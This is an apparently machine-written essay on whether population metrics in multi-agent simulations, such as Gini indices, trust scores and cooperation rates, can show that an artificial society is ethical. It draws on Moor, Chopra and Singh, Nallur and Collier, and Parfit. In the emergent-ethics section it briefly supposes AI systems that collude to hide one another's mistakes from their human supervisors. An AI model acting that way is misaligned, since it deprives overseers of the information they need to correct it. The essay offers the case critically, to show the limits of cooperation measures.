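# Whether fairness, trust and cooperation metrics over populations of agents can count as machine ethics

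## The question and the background it needs

Researchers simulate, and in some cases deploy, populations of artificial agents that share an environment, trade with one another and compete for resources. They usually describe the results with measures of the whole population, such as how evenly rewards are distributed, how much the agents trust one another and how often they cooperate. Some researchers present a population that scores well on these measures as ethical. That brings their work under machine ethics, the study of how to make machines behave ethically and what it would mean for them to do so.

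In an invented case, one hundred software agents draw on a common stock of food for a thousand rounds. At the end, their designers report an equality score of 0.95, on a scale where 1 means every agent received the same amount. Average trust is 4.6 out of 5. Agents helped in 90% of the encounters where they could either help another agent or take advantage of it. The designers conclude that they have built an ethical society.

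Each of these ingredients appears in published work, though in separate studies. *Emergence World* (2026) is a platform on which AI agents run a small society over long periods. It reports the Gini index of the agents' credits, which is 0 when all agents hold the same amount and 1 when one agent holds everything. It treats a value below 0.40, together with brisk trading, as a sign of a "well-functioning, redistributive economy". *From Blueprint to Reality* (2026) simulates the political scientist Robert Putnam's theory of social capital. It gives each agent trust scores out of 5 and includes them in the prompt the agent uses to decide whether to cooperate.

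The step to ethics is clearest in *Blueprints for Machine Ethics*, by Kremer-Herman, Gupta and Severson (2024). They programmed agents in Sugarscape, a simulation of foragers on a grid, to follow utilitarianism, altruism or egoism, and compared the resulting societies. The utilitarian societies were more than twice as likely to survive and gathered three times the resources. Here "ethical" describes the rule each agent follows, and the population figures measure how well a society of such agents does. The designers in the invented case want to go further and call the society itself ethical because of its scores.

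They are right only if four conditions hold. The numbers must measure equality, trust and cooperation, not just something similar. Those properties must matter morally in this population, where it is not obvious that anyone can be harmed. Nothing the numbers leave out can be bad enough to overturn the verdict, as it might be if the agents shared food equally but had taken it from someone else. And "ethical" must be a word that can apply to a population.

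### Machine ethics and Moor's four kinds of agent

Earlier research on ethics and computing dealt mostly with how people use machines. *Machine Ethics*, a 2011 collection edited by Anderson and Anderson, contrasts that older subject with the development of ethics for the machines themselves. The field took shape in computer science at a symposium hosted in autumn 2005 by AAAI, a large scientific association for AI research. *Preface for The Machine Ethics Workshop*, which Yamakawa, Slavkovik and colleagues wrote for a successor event in 2026, credits that symposium with starting the field. AAAI's 2005 proceedings include papers on a mobile robot with utilitarian principles, on duty-based machine ethics and on Asimov's laws of robotics.

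Definitions of the field still differ in ways that affect the invented case. Yamakawa and colleagues define its subject as the behaviour of machines towards people and other machines. Anderson and Anderson want machines to have ethical principles, or a procedure for resolving dilemmas, and to make their own ethical decisions. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes the field as concerned with ethical reasoning by computational systems. A cooperation rate records behaviour, so it clearly fits the first definition, but it gives no direct information about reasoning.

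Some philosophers doubt that machine ethics is a single subject. Moor (2006), in *The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics*, observed that it is hard to establish whether machine ethics exists without agreement on what counts as machine ethics. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further, arguing that weak versions of the idea risk crediting a machine with "an ethics" when it does not reflect, or does not even act, while strong versions require artificial moral agents, of which there may currently be none.

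James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, also supplied the field's best-known classification of ethical agents. *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (Moor, 2007) distinguishes "at least four kinds", and Moor explained the scheme for general readers two years later.

An ethical-impact agent is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. Moor's examples in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* include a digital watch that encourages its owner to be on time and the robotic camel jockey, which reduced the exploitation of children as riders in Qatar.

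An implicit ethical agent is a machine whose designers built ethical considerations, typically safety or security, into the way it works. For example, a cash machine has to pay out the right amount and check that the account holds enough money. It does this by what Moor calls designed reflexes, and doesn't need to weigh one principle against another.

Explicit ethical agents can identify and process ethical information in various situations and work out a reasonable answer when principles conflict. They act "from ethics, not merely according to ethics". Moor had no working machine as an example, so he used Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, which consult three laws before they act. He also imagined a robot that distributes aid after a hurricane and has to decide whom to help first.

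Full ethical agents make ethical judgements too, but they also have consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity to have thoughts about things). Moor's example is a normal adult human.

A machine can belong to more than one of Moor's kinds, and the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be a matter of degree. Belonging to a kind also does not mean that a machine behaves well. Moor counts the cash machine as an implicit ethical agent, but a computer that sends spam because of a virus as an implicit *unethical* one. Someone who calls a society ethical may therefore mean either that ethics applies to it or that it behaves well.

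Moor thought explicit agents were the right target for research, though in 2007 he still considered them futuristic. To gather evidence of a machine's ethical competence, he proposed comparing its decisions with human judgements or asking it to justify its decisions. Language models now produce justifications on request, but whether this makes them explicit agents remains open. In a talk that Yamakawa and colleagues summarise, the researcher Elizaveta Tennant warned that AI may mimic behaviour without understanding the moral stakes.

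All four kinds describe single machines, so placing a population in any of them takes further argument. The hundred agents in the invented case have effects, but that does not show that their society is itself an agent with effects of its own. The society's designers may have written a fair sharing rule into the environment, much as engineers write a withdrawal limit into a cash machine. The built-in virtue might then belong to the rules and not to the agents governed by them. A society that debated moral questions and voted on them would look more like an explicit agent, though somebody would still have to show that the vote expresses a judgement of the group. Researchers can compute scores for equality, trust and cooperation without settling whether the group decides anything, so the scores do not supply these arguments.

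There are nonetheless two good reasons to study ethics among many agents. Nallur and Collier (2019), in *Ethics by Agreement in Multi-agent Software Systems*, object that existing approaches assume only one autonomous machine in the system. They describe an elder-care home where robots with different roles, and possibly different moral programming, look after the same residents. *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) adds that even a full ethical agent would have to work alongside others that may not share its ethical preferences, or may have none. Assessing the group itself is a further step, which researchers take under names such as macro ethics (the assessment of a whole system and its norms) and emergent machine ethics (the study of ethics that arises within societies of AI systems).

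### Terms for describing a population

A multi-agent system is a set of agents, artificial or human, that act in a shared environment and affect one another. Its state is everything the model records about the agents and the environment at one moment. In the invented case, the state would include how much food each agent holds and how far it trusts each of the others. The system's history is the sequence of states and actions that led to that state.

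*Measuring Value Alignment* (2023) sets out a standard formal version, with a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A* and a set of transitions *T* ⊆ *S* × *A* × *S*. A transition (*s*, *a*, *s′*) means that action *a* takes the world from state *s* to state *s′*. A history is a path of transitions, each beginning in the state where the previous one ended.

Reward is the numerical signal that a learning agent tries to maximise, and designers choose what earns it. An agent's return is the total reward it collects over a run. A high return shows that the agent did well by the reward signal, which may not correspond to anything good for the agent or for others.

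A population metric is a number that researchers compute from the states or histories of all the agents in a system. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) includes a simple one, the sum of all agents' rewards in an episode divided by the number of time steps:

*U* = (*R*¹ + *R*² + … + *Rᴺ*) / *T*

Here *T* is the number of time steps and *N* is the number of agents. Four agents with returns of 10 each produce the same *U* as four agents with returns of 40, 0, 0 and 0. Because a total can hide such inequality, the same work also reports an equality score. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) similarly uses two metrics in a simulation of where people choose to live. The main metric compares the agents' total utility with the best attainable total, and a separate Gini index shows whether some city blocks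 are nearly empty.

Population metrics differ in which part of the record they use. *Emergence World* computes its Gini index from credits at the end of the run, so any two histories that finish with the same balances receive the same value. A cooperation rate depends on the history, since it counts choices that agents made during the run. A population metric also may not cover every agent. The Gini index in *Emergence World* covers only surviving agents, in a population of at most ten, so an agent that dies drops out of the calculation.

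Most population metrics are proxies, measurable quantities that researchers use in place of a concept they cannot measure directly. *You Only Align Once* (2026) uses a version of Sugarscape in which agents need both sugar and spice and must trade to survive. Its metrics include the share of interactions that end in a completed trade and, among deaths from natural causes or starvation, the share from natural causes. The design also includes an external moral assessment of each agent's behaviour, so the trade and survival figures do not also have to measure morality.

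A moral agent can act rightly or wrongly, and a moral patient can be wronged or benefited. A newborn child is a moral patient but not a moral agent, and most adults are both. If the agents in a simulation are neither, dividing reward points unequally among them wrongs none of them, and the result matters morally only because of how such a system might affect people.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Much of the research on cooperation uses social dilemmas, situations in which each agent gains by defecting even though everyone does better if everyone cooperates. The smallest example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players, A and B, each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

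| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A gains one point by defecting, getting 4 instead of 3 if B cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. B faces the same choice. If both defect for this reason, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. A and B get equal points in both outcomes, so an equality score alone cannot distinguish the two.

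Repeating the game changes the incentives. Suppose that after every round there is a probability *p* of another, and that B cooperates until A defects and then defects for good. A can expect to earn 3/(1 − *p*) by always cooperating and 4 + *p*/(1 − *p*) by always defecting. Cooperating earns at least as much whenever *p* is one third or more, so even a player with no concern for anyone else then has no reason to defect from the start.

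Learning agents that pursue only their own reward can also cooperate. *In Trust We Survive* (2026) adds a trust mechanism to such agents. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they maintain cooperation with partners who reciprocate and hold up against partners who defect often. Agents could therefore cooperate 90% of the time whether or not they care about one another.

### Three readings of the claim

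The designers of the invented society could mean any of three things when they call it ethical because of its scores, and different findings would count against each.

On the identity reading, being ethical is the same thing as scoring high on the metric, so the score cannot miss any further ethical fact about the society. Sierra et al. (2021) come close to this view when they treat values as a means to assess the worth of a state of the world, and hold that a value gets its social meaning from the outcomes of the actions aligned with it. Montes and Sierra, in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, apply the same consequentialist view to the design of norms for multi-agent systems. They also examine how compatible several values are with one another, which suggests that they do not equate ethics with any single number. A single clear case of a population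 that scores high but is not ethical, or is ethical but scores low, would refute the identity claim. The case can be hypothetical, because an identity has to hold in every possible case. The identity reading is part of an older dispute about whether moral facts can be reduced to measurable ones.

The component reading makes the weaker claim that the measured property is one part of what makes a population ethical. A cruel society with a high equality score does not refute this claim, since the society may lack the other parts. If defenders think equality is necessary, a single ethical population without it would refute them. If they think equality only contributes, a critic has to compare two populations that are alike in every other morally relevant respect and show that the more equal one is no better for it. A critic could test cooperation in a similar way, using companies that fix prices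 together, since they also cooperate. A defender may reply that cooperation counts only when its aims are acceptable, but then the component is cooperation with acceptable aims, which a plain cooperation rate does not measure.

The evidence reading treats the score as fallible evidence of a separate ethical property, much as a fever is evidence of an infection. Isolated counterexamples do not refute this reading, since fallible evidence sometimes misleads. It requires only that ethical populations be more likely to score high than unethical ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% of simulated societies are ethical, that 90% of those score high, and that 30% of the others do too. A high score then raises the probability that a society is ethical from 20% to about 43%. If 90% of the unethical societies also scored high, the probability would stay at 20%, and the reading would fail for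 that metric. To find out which situation holds, researchers need a way to judge whether a society is ethical without relying on the score.

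## Stating what the metric is claimed to show

The designers of the invented society call it ethical because of its scores for equality, trust and cooperation. Nobody can test that claim as it stands, since the designers have not said how the numbers bear on ethics. An assessment should therefore begin by writing the claim out in four parts:

- what the word "ethical" describes, which could be each agent, the population, the institution whose rules the agents follow, or the designer
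- which property the claim rests on, such as equal shares of food
- which of the three readings applies: identity, component or evidence
- whose interests count.

Each part affects which evidence is relevant. If "ethical" describes the designers, an assessor needs to know what they intended and could have foreseen, and can learn little about either from the scores. If it describes the agents, the assessor has to look at how they make choices, because a rule in the environment might force them to share. It matters just as much whose interests count. Suppose the common stock of food belongs to a nearby village. The villagers' loss does not affect the verdict if only the agents' interests count, but if the villagers' interests count too, the equality score omits the people who lost the most.

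Stated in full, the designers' claim might be that equal division of food is evidence that the population is ethical, where only the interests of its hundred agents count. This is more modest than saying they have built an ethical society, and it is specific enough to dispute. A critic could show that unethical populations divide food just as equally, or that the agents have no interests to count. Researchers in machine ethics fill in the four parts very differently, often without saying so.

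### Calling a whole system ethical

Chopra and Singh (2018), in *Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large*, use "ethics in the small" for work on the decisions of individual agents. They argue for "ethics in the large", which concerns whether the sociotechnical system that agents belong to is itself ethical. Such a system consists of people and organisations, the software that acts for them, and the norms that govern their dealings. Chopra and Singh's example is Jean Valjean, who steals bread in Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables* to feed his sister's family. Stealing is wrong, and so is letting the family starve. They fault the society that left him only those choices, and do not judge Valjean himself.

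They define a system as ethical at a given time, relative to a set of values, exactly when its outcomes at that time align with those values. Complying with rules is not enough. In their example, a mortgage lender's algorithm does not use race but still rejects worthy black applicants. A regulator clears the lender of wrongdoing because it broke no fair-lending rule, was not negligent and did not foresee the result. The outcomes are still questionable, and the regulator may decide to change the rules. An assessor who judged only the lender could therefore reach a different verdict from one who judged the lending system.

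Chopra and Singh accept that two systems may each be ethical by their own values and unethical by the other's. A slaveholding society could then be ethical by the slaveholders' values. This doesn't refute the definition, which does not imply that such a society is ethical without qualification. Chopra and Singh also hold that good governance involves identifying all the stakeholders, who would include enslaved people, and checking that the system satisfies their values. But this is not part of the definition. Anyone who uses the definition to defend a metric therefore has to name the values and argue separately that they are the right ones. In the invented case, a score of 0.95 almost settles whether the system is ethical if equal shares are the only value, but it settles very little if the villagers' livelihood is also a value.

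Singh's 2019 talk *Engineering Ethical Multiagent Systems* describes an ethical society as one that produces ethical outcomes for its members. This definition is useful only if we know what an ethical outcome is, and for that Singh turns to the philosopher John Rawls. He presents Rawls's difference principle as reducing the gap between the best and worst outcomes, and also equates it with maximin, the rule that prefers the outcome whose worst-off member fares best. But reducing the gap and maximin can favour different policies. A policy that gives two people 3 and 5 points has a wider gap than one that gives them 2 and 3, but maximin favours it because the worse-off person gets more.

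The talk includes a simulation of phone agents that decide who may see their user's location. Singh lists four "measures of ethicality" for each interaction: the best individual result, the worst (maximin), the average, and fairness, which is 1 divided by the gap between best and worst. In a society with mixed attitudes to privacy, agents that weighed their companions' preferences as well as their user's scored 1.05 for fairness, against 0.78 for agents that chose the most common sharing policy. The worst-off person also did better (0.77 against 0.57), so fairness and maximin both favour the agents that considered companions, although the best-off person did worse (1.72 against 1.84). All four measures cover only the people the agent recognises as stakeholders, so they would miss a loss to anyone else.

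By then, Singh's group had begun to treat the choice of which people to consider as a separate question. *New Foundations of Ethical Multiagent Systems* (Murukannaiah, Ajmeri and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes stakeholders, who have an interest in a system, from principals, the stakeholders who also act in it. When a hospital transfers a patient, the nurse and the physician are principals, but the patient generally is not. A cooperation rate that covers only the principals' choices could therefore be perfect even if the patient suffers.

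Murukannaiah and colleagues want to assess systems by simulation and formal verification, always against a stated "ethical posture". An egalitarian posture minimises disparity in how far stakeholders get what they prefer, while a utilitarian one maximises total welfare whatever the disparity. A simulation could show how well a system respects egalitarianism, but not whether egalitarianism is the right posture. They also warn that value preferences cannot in general be read as expected utilities, which is another reason not to treat an agent's return as a measure of what a stakeholder values.

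Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022), in *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems*, call this approach "macro ethics". It covers all of a system's ethically relevant features, while micro ethics covers a single agent's decisions. Woodgate and Ajmeri reviewed 60 papers and identified twelve key ethical principles that researchers have used or could use for macro ethics, including utilitarianism, egalitarianism and maximin.

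Woodgate and Ajmeri's overall goal is fairness, which they define as non-discrimination, the absence of prejudice based on sensitive attributes. Singh's fairness measure doesn't capture this, because a society could have a small gap between its best-off and worst-off members while every member of one ethnic group was at the bottom. If the agents in a simulation have no sensitive attributes, an equality score cannot detect discrimination at all. Woodgate and Ajmeri also exclude meta-ethics, the study of what moral judgements mean, from their review, so it doesn't cover whether a population is the kind of thing that can be ethical.

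### Ethics that emerges among machines

Nallur and Collier doubt that designers can foresee every interaction among machines with different moral programming, so they propose "ethics by agreement". Agents would play a series of different games, including the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and recognise one another from game to game. They would predict the consequences of their actions and propose rules of behaviour for others to accept or reject. This would produce a code of conduct made up of permissions, obligations and prohibitions. A code that persists among a majority of agents through the tournament would form the ethics of their society. Nallur and Collier were still developing the proposal and report no results.

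An anthropologist writing about a people's ethics uses the word in the same way, to describe what they accept. The agents' code would partly reflect each agent's capabilities and negotiating strength, so strong agents might get rules that suit them. A high compliance rate would not count in the code's favour either, because the design does not allow agents to break a code they have agreed to.

Nallur and Collier foresee that the agents might settle on a stable code that people find unpalatable. They suggest preventing this with a grammar that makes certain codes impossible to construct. Someone has to decide what the grammar forbids, which brings the designer's moral judgement back in. Agreement among the agents could still help work out details that no designer anticipated. But the share of agents following a code does not show whether the grammar should have excluded it.

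Emergent machine ethics raises the same problem on a larger scale. *Report on the First International Workshop on Emergent Machine Ethics*, which covers a January 2026 meeting in Singapore, divides the programme into three "pillars". One of them, Ethics Emergence Dynamics, studies how ethics emerges from a descriptive, "value-neutral" stance. But the programme as a whole aims at "co-creative ethics", norms that humans and AI systems form by interacting and that promote symbiosis between them.

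A person can describe something neutrally and still want a particular result. An epidemiologist can explain how a disease spreads without calling it bad, and still hope to stop it. Suppose a company's AI systems develop a norm of hiding one another's mistakes from their human supervisors, and reliably cooperate in doing so. A value-neutral researcher should record the norm and explain why it is stable, while someone who wants co-creative ethics should count it as a failure. Both can be right, as long as the researcher uses "ethics" to mean accepted norms and the person judging the result uses it to mean good norms.

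A problem arises only if someone measures a high rate of cooperation, reports that ethics has emerged, and then treats this as progress towards the desired kind of ethics. Proponents of the programme do not claim that AI societies will develop co-creative ethics automatically, and they see formal methods as complementing their own. They can keep the neutral stance and the goal, but they need a separate argument that symbiosis is good and a separate way to measure symbiosis.

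### Ethics as low free energy

Some proposals build the moral standard into a formula. Lerma and Peñaloza (2025), in *NAEL*, define ethical behaviour in terms of minimising unpredictability and harm across all agents and systems, whether human, organic or synthetic. NAEL stands for Non-Anthropocentric Ethical Logic. It draws on active inference, a theory on which agents constantly predict what they will observe and act to reduce the mismatch between prediction and observation. The mismatch itself is hard to measure, so the theory uses a proxy called free energy:

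*F*(*o*) = E[log *Q*(*s*) − log *P*(*o*, *s*)]

Here *o* is an observation and *s* is a hidden state of the world. *Q* is the agent's belief about that state, *P* is its model of how states and observations occur together, and E is the average over the states according to *Q*. For a whole system, Lerma and Peñaloza add up the expected free energy of all *N* agents and a term for the environment:

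*G* = E[*F*₁] + E[*F*₂] + … + E[*Fₙ*] + *F*(environment)

An agent using NAEL first discards actions that are too likely to violate its ethical principles. It then chooses the remaining action with the lowest *G*.

Lerma and Peñaloza's example is an agent that distributes water in a drought-stricken valley with two communities and a wildlife sanctuary. The first plan gives 70% of the water to one community, 30% to the other and none to the sanctuary. The second gives each community 40% and the sanctuary 20%. The agent prefers the second plan if its *G* is lower. They give no figures, so the ones here are invented to illustrate how the choice can depend on the weight given to ecological balance. Suppose the communities contribute 1 and 4 to *G* under the first plan and 3 each under the second, while the environment contributes 6 under the first and 3 under the second. The totals are 11 and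 9, so the agent chooses the second plan. If the designers had given ecological balance no weight, the environment might contribute 2 under either plan. The totals would then be 7 and 8, and the agent would choose the first plan.

The weights enter through a function that specifies which outcomes the agent prefers. This function also provides the best reply to the objection that a strict curfew makes a town predictable without making it ethical. If the agent's preferences include people's freedom, the curfew conflicts with them and could raise the expected free energy. The reply works, but it means that most of the moral content is in the preferences, and minimising *G* only puts them into effect.

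Two details of the valley example make the proposal harder to interpret. Poor data about a community may lower the priority the agent gives it, so people could receive less water because their sensors are bad. The agent may also choose the 40–40–20 plan even where it conflicts with a short-term obligation, which is hard to reconcile with discarding violations first. Lerma and Peñaloza acknowledge that formal guarantees of ethical safety remain an open challenge, especially while the ethical goals are imprecise.

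### Ethics as wellbeing or cooperation

Kremer-Herman and colleagues use more familiar quantities in the simulated societies they call a digital terrarium. They say they study measurable outcomes of societal wellbeing, in the tradition of consequentialism, which judges actions by their results. For each decision rule, they ran 500 simulations of 5,000 time steps, each starting with 250 agents. They recorded population, death rates, age at death, total and average wealth, and how long agents could live on their current resources. They propose these metrics as "necessary pillars for successful societies" and take a deficiency in any one as a sign of potential failure, though they do not consider the list complete.

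The utilitarian societies did best on most of the metrics, but they had a slightly higher death rate and lower average wealth than the others. The researchers explain that early killing and starvation had wiped out most agents in the rival societies, leaving the few survivors with little competition. Average wealth excludes dead agents, so the survivors look prosperous. This explanation is plausible, but it requires a judgement about which numbers to trust. Because the metrics do not provide that judgement, the case fits the evidence reading much better than the identity reading.

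The utilitarian agents measure happiness by gains in sugar and spice, the two resources they need to live, and choose the action that produces the greatest total gain for themselves and their neighbours. Several of the success metrics depend on the same resources, so the experiment tests whether agents who pursue shared resources end up with thriving societies. That is informative, but narrower than testing whether their rule is ethical. An agent facing death can register its unhappiness in the calculation, but its neighbours' gains can outweigh it. Kremer-Herman and colleagues call this unsettling and recognise it as a key criticism of utilitarianism. They also say their model captures only a fraction of what Jeremy Bentham, whose theory they adapted, meant by utility.

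*Ethical Attractors* (Jariwala, 2025) treats cooperation statistics as ethics more openly than any other work discussed here. Jariwala claims to turn ethics "from a philosophical aspiration into an engineering target", and defines an ethical attractor as a set of population states that meets three conditions. Populations that start nearby end up in it (convergence), they change little once there (stability), and an observer can detect it from coarse statistics with few errors (observability). Jariwala describes these attractors as basins of cooperation, but none of the three conditions mentions cooperation or anyone's welfare.

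The omission matters in Jariwala's own simulation, which places agents on a 64 × 64 grid. Under one of its update rules, an agent with *n* cooperating neighbours cooperates with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*k*(*n* − 2))), where *k* is 4 in the best-fitting run. Each agent has four neighbours, so it cooperates about 99.97% of the time when they all cooperate and defects equally often when they all defect. Universal defection is therefore as stable as universal cooperation, and as easy to detect. The rule also doesn't depend on payoffs, so agents conform to their neighbours whether or not anyone benefits.

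Jariwala could add cooperation as a fourth condition, but the simulations raise other difficulties. The detector signals an attractor only when average cooperation exceeds 0.9, while the fitted curve levels off at about 0.82. In a separate experiment, learning agents played the prisoner's dilemma against fixed opponents. With symmetric payoffs, they cooperated 98.5% of the time with tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the other player's last move, and 4.3% of the time with an opponent that moved at random. The learning method was the same, so the cooperation rate reflects the opponent as much as the learner. Jariwala would also still need to explain why cooperation is good, and for whom.

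### Proving properties of an ethical reasoner

Formal verification uses mathematics and logic to check whether a system satisfies a specification. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher ask which properties of an ethical reasoner to verify. They would like to prove that the reasoner always does the right thing, but people disagree about what is right in many dilemmas. One common response is to ask stakeholders for their values, build those values into the system and have the stakeholders approve the result. Dennis and Fisher argue that this is not enough, citing a smart home that would not evacuate its occupants during a fire.

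The home followed the doctrine of double effect, a principle from Catholic theology for actions with both good and bad consequences. Among other conditions, the good must outweigh the bad, and the bad must not be the means to the good. Having the lights on had a value of −1 because it uses electricity, and having people safe had a value of 10. At night, people could leave only if the lights were on, so evacuating them would produce a total of 9. But the doctrine forbade the evacuation because having the lights on was a bad consequence and a means to their safety.

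A stakeholder could have approved every value in this model, since electricity costs money and safety matters far more. The developers did not anticipate the result and could not agree on how to fix the system. Under Chopra and Singh's definition, a failed evacuation correctly counts against the system because it conflicts with the occupants' values, but only after it has happened. A proof or a test could find the fault before anyone moves in.

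Dennis and Fisher distinguish two kinds of property worth checking. One is that the system correctly implements its ethical theory. For a robot following Asimov's laws, they checked every combination of rankings for two or three possible tasks. The robot broke the third law, which protects its own existence, only when every alternative broke the first or second. The other is that the system has the right rules, which they check against specific scenarios. For instance, an uncrewed aircraft making an emergency landing should land on a public road only if no empty field is available.

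Their examples concern single reasoners, but an assessor could ask for similar guarantees about a population. The designers of the invented society might try to prove that no agent ever starves while another has food to spare. A single violation would refute that claim, whereas an average over a thousand rounds could hide many violations. The proof's value would still depend on how well the model represented the society and on whether preventing starvation was the right requirement.

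### Five claims compared

The table classifies five of these claims by the four parts. The classifications are interpretations, because none of the researchers uses the terms identity, component and evidence in this way. Where a proposal does not fit one reading neatly, the entry gives the closest one.

| Source | What "ethical" or "ethics" describes | Property | Reading | Whose interests count |
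|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chopra and Singh | A sociotechnical system | Outcomes that align with stated values | Identity, relative to those values | Those reflected in the chosen values |
| Nallur and Collier | The code of an agent society | Persistence among a majority of agents | Identity, in a descriptive sense | The bargaining agents, with limits on codes that people find unpalatable |
| Lerma and Peñaloza | An agent's behaviour | Low expected free energy across the system | Close to identity, with added obligations and prohibitions | All modelled agents and the environment |
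| Kremer-Herman and colleagues | The rule that agents follow | Survival, long life and resources in the resulting society | Evidence | The simulated agents |
| Jariwala | A set of population states | Stable and detectable cooperation | Close to identity | The players, through their payoffs |

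## Measuring fairness, and the moral choices inside the formula

Anyone who reports how fairly a population shares something has made four choices: what to count, whom to include, over what period to add up the shares, and which formula to apply. The designers of the invented society reported an equality score of 0.95, but different choices could have produced a very different score from the same simulation.

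### What to count, for whom and over how long

Most simulations measure how evenly agents share reward, since the software already records reward. But equal rewards can hide unequal burdens. If two of a hundred agents gather all the food and everyone then eats the same amount, the equality score is perfect for food but very low for work. Equal opportunities can also lead to unequal results. If a lottery gives 40 units of food to one of four agents, each has the same chance of winning and receives 10 units on average, but three of them get nothing in any one draw.

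Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, had pairs of language models debate how to divide scarce hospital resources among eight patients. They scored each patient's allocation by the share of that patient's clinical needs it met. A need counts as met if the patient gets any of the resource, so one hour of nursing scores the same as twenty. Their utilitarian metric multiplies each patient's share by the patient's chance of survival. Meeting all the needs of someone with a 20% chance therefore adds a quarter as much as doing so for someone with an 80% chance. This weighting may be reasonable in triage, but it is a moral decision made before any question about equality arises.

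The choice of whom to include can create or remove measured inequality. Suppose two agents in one village have 10 units each and two in another have 4 each. Each village has a Gini index of 0, but the four agents together have an index of 0.21.

The period over which fairness is measured matters in a similar way. If two agents take turns eating one unit of food per round, the Gini index for each round is 0.5, the highest possible value for two agents. Over any even number of rounds, it is 0. Measuring over the longer period seems right when the agents are sharing a swing, but wrong when both need the food every day.

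### Four formulas applied to four agents

Let *x*₁ to *xₙ* be the returns of *N* agents. Four common formulas for scoring them are:

- **Gini index:** *G* = Σ |*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*| / (2*N* × total return), where the sum covers every pair of agents in both orders
- **Total return:** *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *xₙ*
- **Minimum return:** min(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *xₙ*), which the maximin rule tries to make as high as possible
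- **Nash welfare:** (*x*₁ × *x*₂ × … × *xₙ*)^(1/*N*), the geometric mean of the returns

Chaki and colleagues use the Gini index to represent egalitarianism, a total to represent utilitarianism and the minimum to represent Rawls's theory. The table applies all four formulas to four invented distributions.

| Distribution | Returns | Gini index | Total | Minimum | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
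| A | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 19, 11, 11, 11 | 0.115 | 52 | 11 | 12.6 |
| C | 16, 12, 8, 4 | 0.25 | 40 | 4 | 8.9 |
| D | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0 | 16 | 4 | 4 |

In B, the two agents differ by 8 in three of the pairs and are equal in the other three. Counting each pair in both orders gives a total difference of 48, and dividing by 2 × 4 × 52 gives 0.115.

Each formula leaves something out. The total ignores inequality, so it ranks A and C equally. The minimum ranks C and D equally, although three agents have more in C and nobody has less. Nash welfare gives all four distributions different scores, because doubling any one agent's return raises the score by the same proportion. But if one agent's return is zero, the whole score is zero, so Nash welfare ranks (0, 100, 100, 100) below (1, 1, 1, 1).

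The Gini index also has technical problems when researchers apply it to rewards. Its highest value is 1 − 1/*N*, which is 0.75 for four agents and 0.99 for a hundred, so comparing populations of different sizes can mislead. Learning agents often receive penalties as negative rewards, and the index is undefined if the returns add up to zero. Reward points, unlike food, often have no natural zero, so a designer could avoid this by adding a constant to every return. But adding 10 to each return in C halves its Gini index from 0.25 to 0.125, although the gaps between the agents stay the same.

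It is also hard to match a formula to the moral theory it is supposed to represent. Chaki and colleagues gave one agent documents about an ethical theory and had it debate an agent with no such guidance. The agent with egalitarian documents ended with an average Gini index of 0.264, while the agent with documents on care ethics, a theory centred on relationships and vulnerability, reached 0.131. The agent with utilitarian documents scored 5.17 on the utilitarian metric, while one with documents about prioritising the disadvantaged scored 5.54. Chaki and colleagues suggest that the models, LLaMA 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, have a built-in leaning towards prioritising the disadvantaged. The agents may also have followed their theories badly, or the formulas may capture too little of the theories, and the scores alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

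### The levelling-down objection

The Gini index ranks A and D equally, and both ahead of B, although every agent in B has more than any agent in A or D. A designer could bring B's index down to 0 by destroying eight units of the best-off agent's food, which would benefit nobody.

Derek Parfit's *Equality or priority* (1991) uses such cases to object to telic egalitarianism, the view that inequality is bad in itself. If it is, then moving from B to D makes things better in one respect, even though everyone loses. Parfit thinks this conclusion is fatal to the view. Deontic egalitarians, who think inequality is unjust, can avoid the conclusion by objecting only to inequality that results from someone's wrongdoing. But then a Gini index gives them too little information, because it does not show how the inequality arose.

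An egalitarian designer can reply that the Gini index should be used alongside other measures. For example, multiplying the total by 1 − *G* gives 40 for A, 46 for B, 30 for C and 16 for D. An extra unit then adds 0.25 to the score if it goes to the best-off of four agents and 1.75 if it goes to the worst-off. No agent's gain lowers the score, so levelling down cannot raise it.

This is a good reply for someone who only needs a ranking, but Parfit (2012) argues that it does not rescue the underlying theory. Moderate egalitarians, who value equality among other things, can say that levelling down is always worse overall. But they still have to say that it is better in one respect, and Parfit thinks we should reject a theory that has implausible implications about what can make an outcome better. Defenders of the component reading of an equality score face the same problem, because they have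 to accept that D is better than B in one way, whatever weight they give to the total.

Some egalitarians accept this. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Larry Temkin argues that egalitarians can resist the objection and that it gives them no reason to abandon or seriously revise their view. The objection is strongest if an outcome can be better in some respect only when it is better for somebody, which an egalitarian can deny. Many people think it is bad when a cruel person flourishes, for example, even if it harms nobody. If fairness also matters apart from its benefits to individuals, D can be fairer than B and still be a much worse place to live.

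Martin O'Neill argues in *What Should Egalitarians Believe?* that we can't decide where egalitarian principles apply without first explaining the different ways inequality can be bad. This is especially important for artificial agents. If inequality is bad because it lets the rich dominate the poor, researchers need to find out whether agents with more reward points can dominate the others. If it is bad because it damages people's self-respect, it may not matter among agents that have no self-respect.

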